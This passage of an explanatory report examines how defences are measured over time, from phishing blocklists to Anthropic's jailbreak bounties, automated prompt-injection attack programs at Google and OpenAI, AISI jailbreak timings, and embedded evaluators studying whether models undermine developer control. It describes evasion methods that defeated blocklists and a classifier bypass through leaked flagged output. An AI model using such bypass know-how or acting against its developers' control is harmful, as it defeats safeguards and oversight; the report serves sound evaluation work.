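| Round | Google, desktop | Microsoft | Opera, desktop | Google, in mobile Chrome and Safari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| July | 100% | 100% | 70% | 56% |
| September | 65% | 61% | 22% | 13% |
| October | 98% | 100% | 65% | 50% |
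| November | 100% | 100% | 59% | 13% |
| December | 100% | 100% | 48% | 70% |

Google's blocklist would have looked mediocre if tested only in September and nearly perfect if tested only a month later. Because the sites had not changed, the researchers knew to look for a fault in the defences. They launched the simple sites again and got the same poor result. The best clue came from sites they had reported only to PayPal. Google had blocked 44.4% of these in May but only 9.3% in September, and PayPal's crawler, the program that inspects reported pages, had not visited most of them. PayPal acknowledged and fixed the fault, which had apparently weakened the protection in several companies' browsers.

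Common evasion methods delayed blocking more than they prevented it. Google typically took about an hour to block sites with basic evasion on desktop computers, and almost three hours when the phishing link passed through a link-shortening service. The share of sites blocked fell from 94.2% to 86.1%. Rarer methods were much more effective. Some real phishing pages appeared only after the visitor moved the mouse, clicked a button or solved a puzzle meant to exclude bots. The team built 324 such sites, and Google blocked none. Microsoft blocked 23, because it mistook disguised code in the puzzle for malware.

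The same approach can compare two versions of a defence without any risk that attackers will move between them. In December 2019 the team reported 54 sites to Google by web address alone and another 54 with a newer tool that added a screenshot and other evidence. Google blocked 11 of the first batch and 49 of the second.

*PhishTime* measured a live defence but not attackers' responses to it, so by a strict definition it was not a field evaluation. The researchers observed real phishers in only two periods, January and August 2019. They tested the mouse, button and puzzle methods in only one round, so the study does not show how quickly the blocklists adapted to them. All the test sites imitated one brand, looked the same in every round, and had no victims whose visits might have alerted a browser. The researchers reported sites directly to Google but reached Microsoft and Opera through intermediaries,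 which probably favoured Google. Because they reported nearly every site, the results apply to phishing that has already been found.

### Outcomes worth recording

A time-ordered score such as AUT measures how well a detector performs, but a field study also has to report what happens to victims and attackers. Attacks that nobody notices distort every measure of these outcomes, though not always in the same direction.

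| Outcome | What to record | Distortion from unnoticed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | Attacks that achieved their goal, by any method | Too low, and may fall when evasion improves |
| Losses | Money, data or accounts that victims lost | Too low, especially in recent months |
| Attackers' prices | Cost of an account, tool or service that works | Uncertain, because well-hidden sellers are missing |
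| Time to bypass | Time or effort from release to the first successful attack | Too long |
| Time to repair | Time from the first successful attack to a working fix | Too short |
| False alarms | Honest users, messages or files that the defence blocked | Too high if analysts mistake attacks for honest activity |
| Displacement | Changes in attacks on other methods, channels and victims | Usually too low, because defenders know new methods least well |

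Suppose a company releases a filter on 1 January, attackers get past it on 1 March, somebody notices on 1 June, and a fix arrives on 15 June. The filter held for two months and users were exposed for three and a half, but the company's records would show that the filter held for five months and that the repair took two weeks. Paying outsiders for successful attacks can reveal a bypass sooner, although the result then depends on who took part.

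A filter that blocks more phishing sites could still increase losses if it takes longer to block the most visited ones. Oest and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a small fraction of phishing addresses caused most of the damage, and that a delay of about three hours in blocking could mean up to 20% more victims.

Prices are useful evidence because attackers reveal them without meaning to help researchers. Thomas and colleagues found Facebook accounts on sale for 10 cents without a verified phone number and 45 cents to $1.50 with one. They were not allowed to buy any accounts, so they could not check whether the offers were genuine. If they were, phone verification added at least 35 cents to the price of each account.

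The purge of Twitter accounts also shows how attackers can inflate a count of false alarms. The owners of only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked Twitter to restore them, and manual checks showed that 93% of these accounts were fraudulent. Counting every appeal as a mistake would have made the error rate look about 14 times higher. Appeals can also miss mistakes, since a real person who had stopped using Twitter might never have appealed.

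An attack type's share of cases is a poor substitute for the number of attacks. Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) reports that attacks through flaws in internet-facing software fell from a peak of 62% of the cases Cisco Talos investigated to 18% in early 2026, which Talos attributes partly to emergency patches. But the share could have fallen this far with no change in the number of these attacks if other cases had increased. For example, 18 attacks would be 62% of 29 cases but only 18% of 100.

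Percentage changes over one month can mislead as well. Attacks using Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools, fell by 15% in March 2026, after police and companies disrupted it that month. They had risen by 44% in February, according to SC Media, so March was still about 22% above January. Tycoon2FA's share of phishing sites that hide behind a puzzle meant to block bots also fell, from more than three quarters to 41%, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft attributed this partly to other criminals adopting the technique.

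### Finding the attacks that a defence missed

If researchers count attacks using only the filter under test, they miss the attacks that evade it, which makes the filter look more effective than it is. They need at least one source of evidence that does not depend on the filter.

Decoys are one source of attack data that does not depend on the defence being studied. For example, almost any mail sent to an address that nobody uses is spam or an attack, however the filter classifies it. Vu and colleagues used records from decoy servers set up to look like badly configured machines that attackers can use to multiply their traffic. If attackers switched to a method that needs no such servers, the decoys would record a decline even if the total number of attacks had not fallen, so the team also used records from a security company and the attack services' own published counts. Carefully targeted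 attacks will also rarely reach a decoy.

Decoys can also change the behaviour under study. In March 2023, British police revealed that they had set up fake attack-for-hire sites, partly to make customers distrust the real ones. Any resulting drop in purchases would have looked like an effect of the seizures in the data.

Audits of random samples can find attacks that decoys miss, and dividing the sample by score reduces the reading required. Suppose a filter delivers a million messages, 10,000 of them with doubtful scores. Analysts read 1,000 of the doubtful messages and find 50 phishing messages, which implies about 500 in that group. They also read 3,000 of the other 990,000 and find three, which implies about 990 more. An audit of only the doubtful messages would have missed about two thirds of the phishing. The second estimate is very uncertain because it depends on three messages, so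 reading more messages from that group would help most.

Victims notice some attacks that analysts miss, but they report late or not at all, and publicity can increase reports even when attacks do not increase. Researchers can sometimes observe victims without waiting for a report. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured victims' visits to phishing pages over a year while helping to protect tens of thousands of accounts.

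Two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many attacks appear on neither. If an audit finds A attacks, victims report B, and M are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = A × B / M

With 80 attacks from the audit, 50 from victims and 20 on both lists, the estimated total is 200, although the lists contain only 110 different attacks. The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an attack more likely to be on the other. But clumsy attacks are easier for both analysts and victims to spot, so the true total is probably higher. The attacks missing from both lists are likely to include the most skilful.

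## Repeated attacks on live products

A company can test how a defence holds up against determined attackers without waiting for criminals. It pays outsiders to attack a product that is in use or close to release, fixes the weaknesses they find, and runs the test again. Security staff call this red-teaming, or a bug bounty if the company pays for each success. It falls between a laboratory test and a field evaluation, because the attackers can adapt but the company chooses their targets.

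The fullest published record of repeated attacks on a live product concerns Anthropic's weapons safeguard. Later versions cost far less to run than earlier ones. They also seem harder to break, but the evidence is a small number of successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the test along with the safeguard.

### Anthropic's first bounty

Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran the first of these tests for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They invited 405 people, some of them experienced red-teamers, through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. The testers had to get a guarded Claude model to answer ten questions about weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. Anthropic cared most about universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need help at many steps and couldn't tell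 a wrong answer from a right one.

A program scored each reply against a checklist of details drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. A reply passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model. A pass therefore means that the safeguard let through a lot of what the model would otherwise have written, but passing didn't require anyone to confirm that the instructions would work.

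Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No report contained passing answers to all ten questions. No tester passed more than six when the team required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the software around the classifier. The software kept sending text to the user, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier had flagged it. Cunningham and colleagues found the same kind of problem while developing the later versions, and concluded that a bug in the surrounding software can work as well as a jailbreak.

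The testers attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built another version from smaller models, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. This version blocked over 95% of a stored set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The testers spent their 4,720 hours on the prototype, so that effort is not evidence about the later version. Readers could easily assume otherwise if a summary gives both "thousands of hours" and "0.38%".

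### Four later versions

In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design and tested it alongside three successors. The rebuilt design checks the user's request and the model's reply separately. The second, an "exchange classifier", checks the reply in the context of the request. The third adds a smaller classifier in front, which passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The fourth replaces the smaller classifier with the linear probe.

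This time there were eight questions, and an attack was "high-risk" if it got passing answers to more than five. Computation is measured relative to the rebuilt first design.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Of these, attacks that worked on all eight questions | Computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
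| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The drop in extra computing is too large to be a measurement error. If the rebuilt design needed about as much extra computing as the 2025 version, the newest one adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Between the second and third versions, the extra computing fell by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of three came from updating the main classifier rather than from a better design.

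The safeguard's refusal rate fell at first and then rose slightly. The figures come from different periods of live traffic and include requests the safeguard was right to refuse, so the share of legitimate requests refused is somewhat lower. At a rate of 0.05%, a service handling ten million requests would refuse about 5,000.

Resistance to attack is harder to judge. Successful high-risk attacks fell from 0.0187 per thousand attempts for the rebuilt design to 0.0051 for the newest version, but the second figure comes from a single success. Even if the two had been equally easy to break, the newest version would have had at most one of the 14 total successes about 15% of the time by chance.

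Pooling the three successors gives better evidence. Testers found eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design. A gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, but one person may send thousands of variations on an idea, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### What changed between the tests

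The first safeguard design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the newest protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers affect the result more than the underlying model does.

Anthropic also revised the rules before testing the third and fourth versions. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and replaced four of the eight questions. It also gave testers the old questions and their checklists to practise on. These changes probably helped testers find serious attacks, so the later versions may be somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

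Another change works in the opposite direction. Testers of the earlier versions had a limited supply of credits for querying the model, but Anthropic later gave testers free access. Testers who don't have to spend credits will probably make more careless attempts, which lowers the success rate per attempt even if the safeguard is no better. On the newest version, testers averaged one attempt every 32 seconds, so many of them were presumably using scripts.

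Measuring attacks by the hours they took avoids that difficulty but brings others. The people who found the four universal attacks on the first design reported taking an average of 27 hours, and the one universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk attacks took an average of 33 hours on the third version, and the only one on the newest version took 30. These times do not rise steadily, and they leave out everyone who tried and failed. A company planning another round should allow for about 1,736 hours of testing, the total spent by all testers of the newest version, but it would be unwise to assume that a capable attacker needs more than 30.

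In a better-controlled comparison, the same testers would attack the old and new versions in random order, under the same rules, without being told which was which. Anthropic would have had to keep paying people to attack a design it was about to retire, but even a small test of this kind would help distinguish an improvement in the safeguard from a change in who was attacking it.

### Attack programs at Google and OpenAI

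Bounties are slow and expensive, so developers also use software that attacks each new version of a product. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a suite of adaptive attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. Retesting old versions is useful because improved attacks will make each new model look weaker unless the developer also runs them on the previous one.

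OpenAI does something similar for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the aim as finding and patching attacks before criminals use them. ITPro reports that the company used reinforcement learning to train a model that attacks the agent. When this model finds a weakness, OpenAI trains an updated agent on the attacks that currently work, and the search starts again. One search uncovered a new class of prompt injection, according to TechInformed, and OpenAI shipped a security update with a newly trained model and tighter safeguards.

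The measured benefit of a repair like this depends on which attacker the developer tests it against. Suppose an attack program succeeds in 40% of tasks against one version of an agent, and in 5% after the developer trains the agent on those attacks. If the program then learns from its failures and gets back to 35%, the repair blocks most of the known attacks but leaves the agent almost as vulnerable as before to attackers who adapt. A developer who published only the fall from 40% to 5% would be reporting a static test, even though the procedure looked adaptive.

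OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The security of the browser agent therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI finds new attacks and fixes the weaknesses they use before criminals can exploit them. An internal attack program can speed up the fixes, but measuring how far ahead of criminals the company is would require dated records of real attacks.

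### Expert time at the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested AI companies' systems since November 2023. Because it works with several developers, its results depend less on one company's rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that finding one for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

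The 40-fold increase is a real improvement for the defender, and an attacker with little skill might give up, but an expert still needs less than one working day. The comparison covers just two models and one category of request. AISI limits its claim to certain models and kinds of request, and the government announcement adds that protection varies between companies, so the increase is not an industry average.

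The time experts need to break a product's safeguards is also hard to compare between tests. AISI helps developers strengthen their safeguards, and a developer will naturally fix the weaknesses that testers have just demonstrated. The next test may then take longer mainly because the experts' favourite methods no longer work. But the experts will also have had more practice, which should shorten it. Neither effect is easy to remove, though recording which methods the experts tried, and for how long, would at least show whether they spent the time on old ideas or new ones.

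AISI's several hours and the 30 hours in Anthropic's bounty are not directly comparable, because AISI's staff do this work for a living and may have had different access, questions and standards of success.

### Compulsory and recurring tests in other fields

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms selected by their supervisors to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The testers study which criminals or states are likely to target the firm, then imitate their attacks on its live systems, normally without telling the staff who defend those systems.

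Such a test can measure how quickly a bank detects and stops attackers, which an AI bounty leaves out. The bank's testers have to avoid being noticed, whereas Anthropic's testers had permission to send blatant attacks all day. But the public learns almost nothing from the bank's test. The bank sends its supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs, and the law does not require the bank or the supervisor to publish them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a bank did better in its second test than in its first.

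Antivirus testing is much more open. Laboratories such as AV-Comparatives in Austria and AV-TEST in Germany test current products several times a year against malware then in circulation, and publish each product's results, including false alarms. These tests resemble repeated snapshots more than red-teaming, because nobody tries to beat one particular product. Every product in a round faces the same malware, so if one scanner's detection rate falls while the others hold steady, that scanner has probably got worse, whereas a fall across all of them probably means the malware was harder to detect. The published results for AI safeguards discussed here include no comparable series, and each developer chose its own questions, testers and definition of success.

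Many services ask new customers for a video of their face and use a liveness check to detect photographs and masks. Laboratories test these products under an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, which requires separate error rates for each kind of fake. Suppliers often publish only a letter confirming that they passed. The letter applies to one version of the product, so it may become less meaningful as the product changes. It also applies only to fakes held up to a camera, since the standard does not cover attacks that feed an artificial video directly into the software.

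### How invited attackers differ from criminals

People who keep to a bounty's rules face little legal risk and can make hundreds of obvious attempts without losing their accounts. In this respect, a bounty tests a safeguard more severely than real use would.

In other respects, attacking a live product is easier. A tester hands over the method and is paid once, while a criminal can keep it secret and use or sell it many times. Criminals also choose their own goals. Someone who already has most of the knowledge needed for a weapon may want the answer to only one question, not a method that works on eight. Anthropic's decision to pay less for narrower attacks makes sense if amateurs are the main worry, but it gives testers less reason to look for what an expert would want.

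Like laboratory tests, bounties do not measure whether a defence drives attackers to other products (displacement), because a tester who switches to another product earns nothing. Most testers also stop when the bounty closes, whereas a state or a terrorist group might continue for years.

The reward affects who takes part and how long they stay. One full reward of $35,000 for breaking Anthropic's newest version would have come to about $20 for each of the 1,736 hours that all the testers spent. By the same calculation, the 2025 bounty offered about $3 an hour. Testers would have judged their own chances differently, and several could have won, but a specialist with well-paid work elsewhere might reasonably have stayed away.

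### Unclaimed bounties

A bounty that nobody claims is evidence that the people who tried could not easily break the defence. The 95% limit for an audit sample with no evasions in it also works for hours of testing. If successes come at a constant rate and testers find none in H hours, the highest compatible rate per hour is about

3 / H

For the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's 2025 test, that is one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. Ten people of similar ability working full time would put in that many hours in about a month, so the test could not rule out that a small, patient group would succeed. It did suggest that one of these testers would have been unlikely to succeed in an afternoon.

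The phrase "of similar ability" matters because more capable attackers may succeed where a bounty's participants failed. Nobody in the bounty for Anthropic's third version found an attack that worked on all eight questions, so the top prize went unclaimed. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The published record for the newest version contains no universal jailbreak, but the experience with its predecessor is a good reason not to assume that none exists.

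An unclaimed bounty is more informative when the company also publishes the number of active testers, the hours they worked, their best partial result and how much they would have earned for succeeding. Anthropic has published much of this. Without these details, an unclaimed bounty may mean only that few people heard about it or that the terms were bad.

### Who may look inside

Bounty hunters test a product from the outside, without access to the logs that a field evaluation needs. In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies began letting selected outsiders work internally.

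Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, and it decides what belongs in them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

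METR's recent publications show how the terms of its agreements with Anthropic affect its reviews. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. They had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, though readers saw less of the evidence for them.

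One of these publications concerns the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions, and the other concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Neither is about safeguards against misuse. Under a separate agreement, described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consulting company's tasks include testing model safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

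OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's statement that the initial work concerns alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use". He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

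| Assessor | Subject of the work at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid |
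| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Of these, METR's work on monitors is the closest to a repeated attack test. METR has carried out one exercise to find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on another. If METR uses the same methods, the second exercise could show whether the monitors have improved. However, these monitors check for misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models, not for criminals among its customers.

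The conditions also limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff, decides requests for further access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

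None of these announcements commits anyone to study how users' attacks on a released safeguard change over time. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough for such a study, since the company's risk teams presumably see some records of misuse. Keeping customer data out of the published report wouldn't prevent one, because monthly counts of successful attacks, repairs and wrongly refused users needn't identify any customer. But evaluators' methods are too inconsistent to compare easily, according to Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, as reported by EconoTimes. A study over time would need to define successful attacks and wrongful refusals the same way in every report, even if the evaluators or the product changed.
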